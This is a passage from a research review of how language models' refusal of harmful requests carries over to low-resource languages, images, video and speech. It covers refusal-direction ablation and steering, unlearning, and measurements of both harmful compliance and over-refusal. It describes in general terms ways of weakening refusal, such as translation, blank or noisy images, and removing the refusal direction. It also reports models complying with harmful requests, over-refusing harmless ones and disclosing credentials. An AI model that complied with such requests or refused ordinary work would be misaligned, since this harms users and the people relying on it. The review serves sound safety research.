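The score is about 0.17 with D = 10 and about 0.02 with D = 100, but the AUC along the best direction is 0.98 in both cases. A low silhouette score in Bashkir could therefore mean that harmfulness is hard to read, or just that Bashkir prompts vary more in other ways. An AUC for Bashkir would help settle this, but Ivanova reports only silhouette scores.

The studies also use different judges to decide whether a model refused. Aziz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested the same three models on the same number of harmful Yoruba prompts from the same dataset. The first group used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that Gemma failed to refuse 33% of the prompts. The second translated the replies into English, classified them with WildGuard, and found that Gemma failed to refuse 57%. This difference of 24 percentage points is as large as Gemma's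 gap between high- and low-resource languages in the first study.

The evidence conflicts on how much a better threshold can fix. Adjusting the threshold with a few labels closed 85% of Gemma's gap, which suggests the model could already separate harmful from harmless prompts. The same repair closed only 30% of Llama's gap, so a wrong threshold can't be the only problem there. Poor separation and a wrong threshold each explain weak refusal in some models and languages.

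### Sentence retrieval as an early predictor

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found a measure that predicted how well a behavior related to refusal, avoiding toxic text, transferred from English to other languages. They used direct preference optimization to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, then measured toxicity in 17 languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

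The improvement was smaller in some languages than in others, and the researchers tried to predict it from how closely the model matched translations:

1. They took 200 prompts in English and in each of the other languages.
2. For each translated prompt, they looked for the English prompt with the most similar representation.
3. They counted how often this was the correct English original, and averaged the result over the model's layers.

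This retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.66 in two sizes of another multilingual model, BLOOM, and 0.78 in Llama 2.

Retrieval accuracy measures whether each request lies near its own translation, so it would detect the mismatch in the earlier four-point example, which the divergence misses. It requires translated pairs, but they don't need to be labeled harmful or harmless.

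However, a correlation of 0.73 explains only about half of the variation between languages, and with so few languages the true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Romance and Germanic languages had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest drops in toxicity, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest drops and the least training text in mGPT. Retrieval accuracy might therefore be a proxy for the amount of training text or for similarity to English. The study covered 17 high- and medium-resource languages and left out the low-resource ones, where refusal fails most. It also measured toxic continuations instead of refusals, and Li and colleagues note that earlier work found much less transfer for refusing harmful instructions.

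### West African languages, local content and newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers.

These figures are weak evidence about language, for several reasons:

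- There were only 14 prompts per language. If the model refused 5 of 14, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%, so the order of the four languages is unreliable.
- The English prompts were blunt, while the others used role-play, history or folklore. That framing could weaken refusal in any language.
- A reply counted as a refusal if it contained certain English phrases or was shorter than 20 words. A longer refusal written in Yoruba would have counted as compliance.

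The paper also defines a score for the share of English refusals that disappear in another language, but the published values are just the English refusal rate minus the other language's rate. The paper's formula would give Igala a score of 0.61 instead of the published 0.55. The benchmark records one harmful answer in each of the four languages, so the failures do occur, but how often is uncertain.

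Faruna wrote the prompts in the target languages, whereas PolyRefuse uses prompts translated from English. Neuwinger and colleagues studied this difference by replacing generic terms in translated prompts with the names of local groups, institutions and events, keeping the rest of the wording the same. The two versions caused failures about equally often, but of the requests that made a model fail in at least one version, fewer than half did so in both. A translated test set can therefore give roughly the right failure rate and still miss many of the failures that local names would reveal.

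Their results for newer models suggest that a large gap between languages is avoidable. Besides the 60-language test described earlier, they ran a second one with 500 original prompts in 44 languages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B complied with at most 0.5% of the harmful prompts, in English or in translation. Harmful compliance rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% after translation in Gemma-4-31B, and from 3.2% to 14.2% in Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model. Apertus-70B is the largest of these, so size alone doesn't close the gap. Averages over many languages can also hide a few where refusal is still poor.

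### Training that reaches unseen languages

If a model already represents harm in Swahili, a developer might be able to improve refusal there without any Swahili training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two copies of the same model and no human-written refusals. The student copy receives a harmful request in one language. The teacher copy also receives the English version, along with an instruction to reason in English before answering in the original language. Training moves the student's probability for each next token toward the teacher's, with more weight on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs.

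They trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested on ten languages. In Llama-3-8B, the failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. Training in four other languages probably taught the model little Swahili, so the result suggests that it could already understand the Swahili requests well enough to refuse them, as Aziz and colleagues would predict.

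In Qwen-3-8B, the Swahili failure rate fell only from 94.9% to 63.8%. Qin and colleagues counted invalid replies as failures, and 57.1% of all replies were invalid, while 6.7% were unsafe. The model had reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a usable answer in Swahili. The same weakness may explain some of the cases where the older Qwen2.5-7B didn't refuse in Amharic even with the direction added, since the judge in that study also counted garbled replies as non-refusals.

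Neuwinger and colleagues also found transfer to unseen languages. When they fine-tuned models on refusals and harmless answers, refusal improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. But some of this improvement may come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds. In Olmo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced harmful compliance from 21.5% to 4.3% but raised over-refusal from 2.7% to 28.4%. Later preference training lowered over-refusal to 19.8%. Qin and colleagues checked for side effects by testing knowledge and mathematics, and their models mostly passed, but such tests don't measure over-refusal.

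### Which kinds of shift fit

Translating the prompts causes covariate shift in the input. Label shift can't explain the failures, because Aziz and colleagues used the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts in every language. The remaining explanations are changes inside the model, and refusal rates for harmless prompts help to distinguish between them.

A downward shift alone would lower refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts. The average rates for high-resource languages give a d′ of about 3.5. If d′ stayed there while refusal of harmful prompts fell to 43.9%, the rate in low-resource languages, the models would refuse only about 1 in 7,000 harmless prompts. But they refused 9.8% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, up from 1.1% in high-resource ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. d′ also falls sharply in each model, to 0.5 in Qwen, 1.1 in Llama and 1.8 in Gemma.

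Some of those refusals of harmless prompts are probably errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. A human check of 600 replies in low-resource languages found that it had wrongly marked 32 of 473 non-refusals as refusals. If it made such mistakes equally often on harmless prompts, the true over-refusal rate would be closer to 4% than 10%. Even then, d′ would be about 1.7, half its value in high-resource languages.

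The slide in the harmfulness scores is real, then, but it can't be the only problem. In Gemma, the other problem is most likely some overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts, because the classifier couldn't recognize nearly all of the prompts that still failed after the repair as harmful. In Qwen, it looks more like a broken link between recognizing harm and refusing, since the classifier recognized most of the prompts that the model still didn't refuse, although some of those replies may have been garbled. Llama seems to have both problems. A harmful request that depends on a local name could also fail because the model has never learned what the name refers to, which changing the threshold or direction wouldn't fix.

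Refusal also transfers well in many cases where the theory doesn't guarantee it. A domain classifier can tell Thai script from English without error, so the bound computed on raw text is useless for Thai. Yet Gemma refused 92.8% of harmful prompts in Thai, compared with 97.9% in English. The bound is just as useless for Amharic, where Gemma refused 72.7% of harmful prompts and Llama refused 9.8%.

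A language's share of Common Crawl is a better predictor of weak refusal, but it can't rank individual languages correctly for every model. Gemma refused far more harmful prompts in Swahili than in Burmese (86.2% versus 54.9%), while Qwen refused fewer in Swahili (22.9% versus 29.5%).

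## Images and video: how much of text refusal carries over

English and Swahili text both reach a language model as tokens from the same vocabulary. Images have no tokens in that vocabulary, so developers usually attach a separately trained vision network to a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. Many of these combined models get little or no safety training on images, which makes them a fairly direct test of whether refusal carries over from text to images.

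### How an image reaches the language model

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears in several of the studies below, has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into 576 vectors. A projector, a small two-layer network, converts each one into a vector of the size that the language model uses for a text token. The language model then processes these image tokens together with the user's prompt tokens.

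The developers first train the projector on images with captions, while keeping the encoder and the language model fixed:

loss = −log P(caption | projected image)

This loss depends only on the caption, so any image tokens that lead the language model to the right caption do equally well, even if they lie far from every text token. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) found that image tokens in a LLaVA-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other, a separation called the modality gap. A linear classifier could almost certainly tell the two kinds of token apart, so the domain adaptation bound for linear rules is useless here.

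Refusal in such a model weakens easily. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) took 1,110 harmful text requests that a model can answer without a picture, and varied only the picture. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Image with noise | Original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
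| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 56.9% | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 32.9% | 31.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 57.1% |

A blank image adds nothing to the request, so the correct answer stays the same and there is no picture to misunderstand. The activations did change, however, and requests with and without images formed separate clusters. Liu and colleagues tested whether this displacement caused the failures by taking it away:

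x* = x_image + α (x_text − x_blank)

The three vectors on the right are the activations for the same request with its original image, with no image, and with a meaningless image, and α sets the size of the correction. Unsafe answers to the original images fell from 61.5% to 3.2% in the smaller LLaVA model.

That result is not very surprising, because when the image is blank and α is 1, x* is exactly x_text, so the correction restores the model's text-only activations. A better test used one shared vector for the whole dataset, which still reduced unsafe answers to 5.4%. Most of the harmful displacement was therefore common to all the requests, although Liu and colleagues computed the shared vector from the same dataset they tested it on.

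### The size of the gap and the rate of unsafe answers

If the displacement weakens refusal, models with a larger gap should give more unsafe answers. Yang and colleagues checked this with the modality integration rate, which compares image and text tokens at every layer:

MIR = log Σ_k [ ‖μ_v − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_v + Σ_t − 2(Σ_v Σ_t)^½) ]

At each layer k, μ_v and μ_t are the average image and text tokens, and the matrices Σ_v and Σ_t describe how the tokens spread around those averages. The calculation first rescales the tokens and drops outliers. Like the divergence, MIR needs no harmful or harmless labels. But it has no maximum and doesn't refer to any class of rules, so a tester can't use it in the bound. It would also miss the failure in the earlier four-point example, because MIR is at its minimum when the two distributions are identical.

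Across fine-tuned models, MIR correlated at 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers. MIR measured before fine-tuning correlated at 0.78 with unsafe answers afterward and at 0.93 with MIR afterward. The gap therefore seems to arise when the projector learns from captions, and later training doesn't remove it.

These correlations are weak evidence because they come from so few models. Yang and colleagues list gap values for only five, and with five models a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.98. The 0.78 correlation is even weaker evidence because two of the models share one pretrained projector and two others share another, so there are only three different pretraining gaps. The models also differ in size and training data, either of which could affect both the gap and safety.

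Yang and colleagues then changed the gap directly, which is much more informative. While training the projector, they added a penalty equal to the average squared distance between every image token and every token of its caption. They included no safety data. Their main test model was a LLaVA-1.5-7B that they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. Its MIR after fine-tuning fell from 3.81 to 1.85, and its unsafe answers changed as follows:

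| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Web photographs matching a harmful text request | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| Generated images matching a harmful text request | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Images with adversarial noise | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| Generated pictures combined with written words | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Pictures of written requests | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average of all seven test sets | 50.4% | 44.8% |

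The penalty reduced unsafe answers most on the web photographs, by 16.3 percentage points. The language model alone gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of those requests, so the penalty removed about two-fifths of the increase that came with the images. But it did not reduce unsafe answers to pictures of written requests, where the harmful content is in the image.

The gap can't be the whole explanation even in this small group of models. After the penalty, the LLaVA model had a smaller gap than ShareGPT4V (1.85 versus 2.53) but still gave more unsafe answers on average (44.8% versus 39.5%). The same penalty worked better in other models, cutting the average by 8.9 points in ShareGPT4V and by 24.3 points in MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's average covers only three of the seven test sets because it couldn't give meaningful answers on the other four.

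The penalty also does more than close a gap. Write v_a for an image token, t_b for a caption token and t̄ for the average of the caption's tokens. Then:

average of ‖v_a − t_b‖² = average of ‖v_a − t̄‖² + average of ‖t_b − t̄‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so training can only reduce the other one. This pulls every image token toward the same average caption vector, whether its patch shows sky or a knife. The caption loss works against this, but some detail may still disappear. Accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 58.2% to 55.6%, while the average over ten ability tests fell by only 1.1 points.

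The experiment shows that this penalty makes unsafe answers less common, but it can't separate the effect of the smaller gap from that of the lost detail. The model may also have become more likely to refuse harmless requests, which the safety tests wouldn't detect because they contain only harmful ones. Yang and colleagues also tried the correction from Liu and colleagues, this time with a vector from a separate dataset. It lowered the average rate of unsafe answers only from 50.4% to 45.2%, and it raised the rate on pictures of written requests from 59.0% to 62.8%.

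### An offset along the refusal direction

A gap matters most when it lies along a direction that affects refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, looked for such a gap in newer models. They computed a refusal direction r̂ from about 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts, then asked the models to caption harmful and harmless images while changing the activations x:

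x′ = x + α (r̂ · x) r̂

This pushes each activation by an amount proportional to its own harmfulness score, whereas ordinary addition pushes every activation by the same amount. Setting α = 1 doubles the score, which moves activations with positive scores toward refusal and those with negative scores away from it. In most layers, the change made models refuse more harmful images than harmless ones. The direction therefore carried useful information about images, even though the researchers had computed it from text alone.

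But it also made the models refuse many harmless images. When applied at one layer of Gemma 3, it led the model to refuse 96.4% of them. This happened because all images, harmful or not, had high scores along the text direction. Suppose harmless images would score −1 and harmful ones +1, but being an image adds 4 to every score. The scores are then 3 and 5, and doubling them gives 6 and 10, which moves both kinds of image toward refusal. Subtracting 4 first restores the scores to −1 and +1, so doubling moves only the harmful images toward refusal.

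D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shared part as the mean activation over 128 images of plain random colors, which contain nothing harmful or harmless, and subtracted it. Their full method also leaves activations with negative scores unchanged, picks one layer using text prompts, and sets the strength of the push from the distance to the nearest text average. Each cell below gives the model's refusal rate on harmless images, then on harmful ones.

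| Model | Unmodified | Pushed without subtracting the mean | Pushed after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% / 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% |

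Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the AUC, so in the threshold model this is the same shift seen in low-resource languages, but upward. Qwen3-VL fits that model well, because its refusals fell for both harmful and harmless images and d′ barely changed, from 3.1 to 2.8. InternVL doesn't fit it, because its refusals of harmless images fell by 54 points while its refusals of harmful ones hardly changed. For InternVL, subtracting the mean must also have changed how strongly the method pushed each activation.

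D'Incà and colleagues report that subtraction improved the separation between harmful and harmless images at most layers, but they measured separation with cosine similarity, which divides each score by the length of its vector. A large shared component makes every vector long, so part of the improvement comes from the measure. The information that distinguishes harmful from harmless images was probably present before subtraction.

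In the unmodified models, images scored so high on the refusal direction that a monitor with a cutoff from text would flag nearly all of them. Yet Molmo2 refused only 0.1% of harmless images and 0.2% of harmful ones. Liu and colleagues also found that adding an image made models refuse less, and that removing the displacement restored refusal. A high score evidently doesn't produce refusal on its own, so a tester who looked only at scores would expect too many refusals, when in fact the model refuses too few harmful images.

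With the text direction, the method also raised refusals of harmful video requests, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. This test had no harmless videos, so it couldn't measure over-refusal. On ordinary image questions, the method lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of college-level problems from 50.8% to 38.2%.

### The 2024 account of layers that misread images

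*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, traced the failure to the layers that determine whether a model refuses. The researchers collected 20,531 images of subjects such as guns, blood and alcohol, and generated a caption for each to test similar content in both forms. Qwen-VL-Chat refused 86.9% of the gun captions, about the same share as the language model inside it, but only 5.7% of the gun images. Adding vision had preserved refusal on text but had not extended it to images.

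To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues converted each layer's activations into word probabilities and looked for the first layer at which the probabilities of words like "sorry" rose more than any others. Blocking attention to the harmful words at those layers reduced refusal more than blocking it at other layers. At the same layers, an image and its caption had quite different activations. When they added the caption's average activation to each image token there, the models refused more of the images.

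They concluded that these layers can't extract meaning from an image as they do from text. The experiment doesn't settle that, because adding the caption's activations also gives the model a verbal description of the picture. The later success with plain colored images suggests that at least some newer models already represent the harm well enough, but that a shared offset hides it.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to bring each image's activations close to those of its own caption. This is a better goal than matching the overall distributions of image and text activations, which can align harmful images with harmless text. The model's refusal rate on gun images was 30.8%, compared with 2.0% for a similar model built on the same language model. That language model's refusal rate on text was 52.5%, so more than half of it carried over to images.

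However, the task was to describe each picture, and many developers would want a model to describe a glass of beer. Under a more ordinary policy, some of the "failures" in this dataset are correct answers, and a higher refusal rate isn't an improvement.

### Harm that appears only in the combination

Sometimes neither the text nor the image is harmful alone. Suppose that someone asks "How do I get my dog to eat this?" or "How do I stop my dog from eating this?", and attaches a photograph of either chocolate or the dog's prescribed pills:

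| Question | Chocolate | Prescribed pills |
|---|---|---|
| Get my dog to eat this | Harmful | Harmless |
| Stop my dog from eating this | Harmless | Harmful |

If all four pairs are equally common, neither the question nor the photograph alone predicts harm. Adding a score for the question to a score for the photograph can't fully separate harmful pairs from harmless ones either. The two harmful pairs have the same total score as the two harmless pairs, because each total includes both questions and both photographs once, so no cutoff can put both harmful pairs above it and both harmless pairs below it. The best cutoff gets one pair in four wrong, so λ is at least 25% for any rule that adds the two scores. Subtracting an offset can't fix this, because it moves all four scores equally.

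Text-only source data can contain the same four requests if people name the object, as in "How do I get my dog to eat chocolate?" A model that refuses or warns correctly on those requests has learned how the parts combine. But the data has no cases where the text says only "eat this" and the dangerous object appears in a picture. Refusal carries over to those cases only if the image tokens affect the model as the object's name would, and training on the caption loss doesn't guarantee that.

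Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call this problem cross-modal safety drift. In their pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the danger, but 53.3% when only the image did. D'Incà and colleagues found a similar drop with one set of harmful images. Molmo2 refused 89.4% of requests when the text was openly harmful and 17.2% when the text was neutral. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate fell less, from 94.7% to 62.0%.

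Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to ignore the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but missed its implications. In one answer, the model correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice on changing its components. In this larger group, the model seems to recognize the object without treating the request as harmful, so better image recognition alone wouldn't fix the problem.

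They also compared pairs of requests with the same image and the same intent, one with openly harmful wording and one without. The two requests in each pair had similar positions on an axis for general meaning but very different positions on the refusal axis. At the layers that affect refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful image tokens received 3.0% of the attention to the image. Those percentages aren't directly comparable, since an image has hundreds of tokens and the harmful part may cover only a few of them.

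To repair the failures, Xiao and colleagues computed a direction from harmful text requests that the model refused and risky image requests that it answered. Adding this direction at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B raised the model's tendency to refuse much more for risky image-text combinations than for harmless ones. They then refined the direction with 300 risky examples and 217 harmless ones, so the final method depends on labeled images and isn't a test of transfer from text alone.

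The refined direction reduced unsafe answers from 46.7% to 19.8% on requests where both parts look harmless. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, which a model couldn't achieve by refusing everything. On one set of harmless questions with harmful images, though, 64.5% of answers were still unsafe, down from 92.5%.

### Unlearning on text alone

Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain answers. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, argued that text data should be enough, since every input ends up in the same language model. Their training objective makes harmful answers less likely and refusals of the same prompts more likely, while keeping answers to normal prompts close to the original model's. They trained only the language model and used no images.

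In LLaVA-1.5-7B, unlearning with text alone cut unsafe answers from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of attacks with images and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Unlearning with image data left 28.5% and 21.0%, and could take six times as much computing. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that it offered no benefit. But the image data they used for unlearning came from a single type of picture. Ordinary fine-tuning on more varied image data cut unsafe answers to 7.9% and 6.8%, so the variety of the training data may explain much of the difference.

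Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested the argument in both directions and in three designs. LLaVA adds projected image tokens to the text. InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 tokens, and IDEFICS feeds image information into many layers of the language model. Text unlearning carried over to a standard set of harmful images in all three, with fewer than 5% of replies failing to refuse. Unlearning on images reduced failures on images to below 1%, but carried over to text much less evenly:

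| Model | Text requests not refused | Text replies that a safety classifier judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 100% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

The bound does not capture this difference. Swapping source and target changes neither the divergence nor λ, so with similar source errors the upper limit is about the same in both directions, whereas the measured transfer in LLaVA differed by direction. The two tests used different prompts, and the text test had only 72, but the gap between LLaVA and InstructBLIP appears on the same 72 prompts.

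Even in the successful direction, a text-trained model can refuse almost every picture in one style and still fail on the same kind of content in another. When Balaji and colleagues gave the text-trained models a more varied set of images containing written requests, between 57.7% and 69.2% of the replies were not refusals. Many of those replies were repetitive or incoherent, and the safety classifier judged only 16.3% to 39.4% of them unsafe. The true rate of harmful compliance is probably higher, because in a human check the classifier missed 74% of the unsafe replies from models after unlearning.

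The activations suggest that, in terms of the threshold model, text unlearning moved LLaVA's cutoff for refusing without changing its scores. Its failures to refuse on the standard images fell from 86% to 1%, but its activations for harmful images hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.95 to the originals. Balaji and colleagues call this a boundary effect. A moved cutoff could also make the model refuse harmless pictures of text. The ability tests wouldn't reveal this because they used general questions.

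Changing only the vision encoder, or only the part that connects it to the language model, produced no transfer to text in any design. So Chakraborty and colleagues were right that the language model is the place to intervene, but wrong to infer that the form of the input hardly matters. Balaji and colleagues suggest that tight connections between image and text help transfer, but this is still a hypothesis because there was only one model for each design. They also say that nobody can currently predict the amount of transfer without testing it.

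Training only the parts of the language model that affected both channels improved transfer from one to the other. Those parts were identified using a small sample from the second channel. This cut LLaVA's unsafe text replies from 13.9% to 1.4%, but its non-refusal rate stayed above 40%, so most of the replies that stopped being harmful became useless answers rather than refusals.

### When an image tool raises the safety score

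Some newer models can call image tools while they work, for example to crop a picture or mark objects in it. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models use such a tool to solve a harmless visual task before receiving a harmful request with an image. The tool call lowered the rate of unsafe answers in all seven models for which they report full comparisons. In Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate fell from 36.1% to 23.8% of 202 requests.

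The picture the tool returned made little difference. The rate of unsafe answers stayed between 24.8% and 26.2% when the researchers replaced it with a harmless picture, an unsafe-looking one or visual noise. An earlier exchange in text alone didn't help, with rates of 35.6% and 38.1%. Something about the complete exchange with the tool seems to matter, though it isn't clear what.

Tian and colleagues explain the improvement with a theorem about projections. Let S be a safety score, where higher means safer, and suppose the model gives an unsafe answer whenever S is below a threshold τ. If the tool call adds αv to the activations, and u is the direction that defines the score, then:

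risk(α) = Pr[S + α(u · v) < τ]

When u · v is positive, increasing α raises every score by the same amount, so requests can move from the unsafe side of the threshold to the safe side but not back. The risk therefore never rises, and it falls if any requests cross.

In the earlier example of a downward slide, adding 0.5 to every score raises refusals of harmful requests from 40% to 60%, while refusals of harmless ones rise only from 0.06% to 0.3%. In the example of overlap, the same addition would raise refusals of harmful requests from 61% to 78% and refusals of harmless ones from 24% to 41%.

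The theorem assumes that one score determines the answer and that the threshold doesn't change, and both assumptions failed in some of the cases above. The theorem and the main comparison also cover only harmful requests, so the tool call may have made the models more cautious in general. But the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that distance from the source always reduces refusal. These models refused more often after a tool call than when asked a single question with a picture, even though a conversation with a tool call is further from ordinary text prompts.

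## Speech: refusal inherited from the text model

Developers usually add speech to a language model the way they add images, by attaching an audio encoder and a projector or similar interface to a model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. If the model represents a harmful spoken request much as it represents the transcript, it could refuse the request without any safety training on audio.

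### Refusal rates for speech and text

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) presented the same openly harmful requests as text, as clean synthesized speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. The table gives English refusal rates, counting safe redirections as refusals.

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
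| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

No model's refusal rate fell by much more than one percentage point in speech, although the bound on raw inputs is useless here. This test had no harmless requests, so Gemini 3 Pro's higher refusal rate in speech could partly be over-refusal.

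Other kinds of refusal carried over less well. When asked to repeat, format, check or save a credential such as a password or card number, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% of the time in clean speech. Developers may disagree about whether a model should refuse such requests, but the model clearly responded differently to text and speech.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *RedVox*, found larger differences using human voices in five languages. Adding silence or background noise to a typed request made unsafe or borderline answers more common in most of the open models tested, by up to 20 percentage points in Voxtral. The request was identical, so this resembles the effect of adding a blank image. Speech generally led to even more such answers, but that comparison is less exact because volunteers spoke the harmful part and typed a short follow-up question,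 so the wording differed from the text version. About a third of the prompts also concerned stereotypes, which models seldom refuse outright.

Researchers can't tell from commercial models how much refusal comes from text training alone, because developers may train these models on speech too. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT-Live voice models to respond safely and checks inputs and outputs during the conversation.

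### Locating the refusal direction in speech models

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) tested whether refusal of spoken requests depends on the audio interface or on the language model behind it. The main model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose language model has 28 layers.

1. They collected 588 harmful prompts in 14 categories from text benchmarks. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject, such as a question about containing malware opposite a request to write it. A synthetic voice read all the prompts aloud.
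2. At the audio interface and at several layers of the language model, they computed a refusal direction from the harmful and harmless speech.
3. They ablated this direction at one place at a time. For the main test, they used 238 pairs from four harm categories that they had left out when computing the direction.

They measured the effect with the refusal margin:

G = log Σ_refusal exp(z_t) − log Σ_compliance exp(z_t)

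Here z_t is the model's raw score for token t as the first token of its reply. The first sum covers typical refusal openings, such as "I" and "Sorry", and the second covers compliance openings, such as "Sure" and "Here". G is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that the reply starts with a refusal opening instead of a compliance opening. G averaged 6.85 for harmful prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1.

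| Where they removed the direction | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Audio interface | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Ablation at layer 16 divided the odds by about 1,200. Ablation at the interface changed them by about 1%, no more than ablating a random direction did. Adding each prompt's original score back at layer 16 restored 95% of the lost margin.

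The audio input may still be important despite the interface result. Setting the encoder's output to zero changed the margin by −4.7 in a small test, and the words of the request have to pass through the interface. They may be spread over many directions and moments in the recording, which a single direction averaged over the whole clip would miss.

Foo and Lee then computed a direction from the same prompts as text, without using the audio parts. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 of the effect of removing the speech direction. Removing the speech direction while the model processed text had 0.73 of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions were related but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.76. This is good evidence that refusal of speech in this model relies on something it also uses for text. It also fits the results in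 *Safety for Whom?*, where Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was the only model that didn't do better on typed queries than on spoken ones.

In each of the other four models (Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5), ablation had far more effect in the language model than at the interface.

### Readable information that refusal does not use

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the direction separated harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly at every language-model layer tested, including layer 8 (AUC of at least 0.997). But removing the direction at layer 8 had only about one-seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16.

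Removing the direction makes the average activations for harmful and harmless speech nearly equal at the last token of the prompt, so later layers must get the distinction from elsewhere. A likely source is the earlier tokens, where the model may represent the request along other directions. Attention can carry that information to the last token after layer 8. By layer 16, much of it has probably arrived, and fewer layers remain to replace what ablation removes.

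Foo and Lee tested part of this idea by removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together. This changed the margin by −6.01, which is 85% of the effect at layer 16 alone. Later layers may therefore compensate when only one layer loses its direction. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so the result isn't conclusive.

The high AUC may also partly reflect sentence form. The harmful prompts were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from a fixed set of templates. A classifier can exploit that difference even if the model doesn't use it to decide whether to refuse.

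A probe (a classifier trained on activations) can therefore give false reassurance about a new channel. If one rule on layer-8 activations separates harmful from harmless requests in both text and speech, λ is small for the class containing that rule, but the model's refusals may not follow any rule in the class. A tester with access to the activations should use ablation to find a layer that affects refusal, then check whether the text direction has the same effect at that layer on inputs from the new channel.

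### Limits of the refusal margin

The size of the effect depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used to compute the direction. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with naturally worded ones, ablation at layer 16 changed the margin by −1.79, which divides the odds by about 6 instead of 1,200. The effect at layer 8 was still much smaller, at −0.03. In a separate control, they computed directions from two groups of harmless prompts. The average change in the margin was 0.47 in absolute value, but one reached 1.89. A direction unrelated to harm can therefore sometimes change the margin as much as the one from natural prompts, and Foo and Lee describe their direction as linked to refusal rather than as a pure measure of harmfulness.

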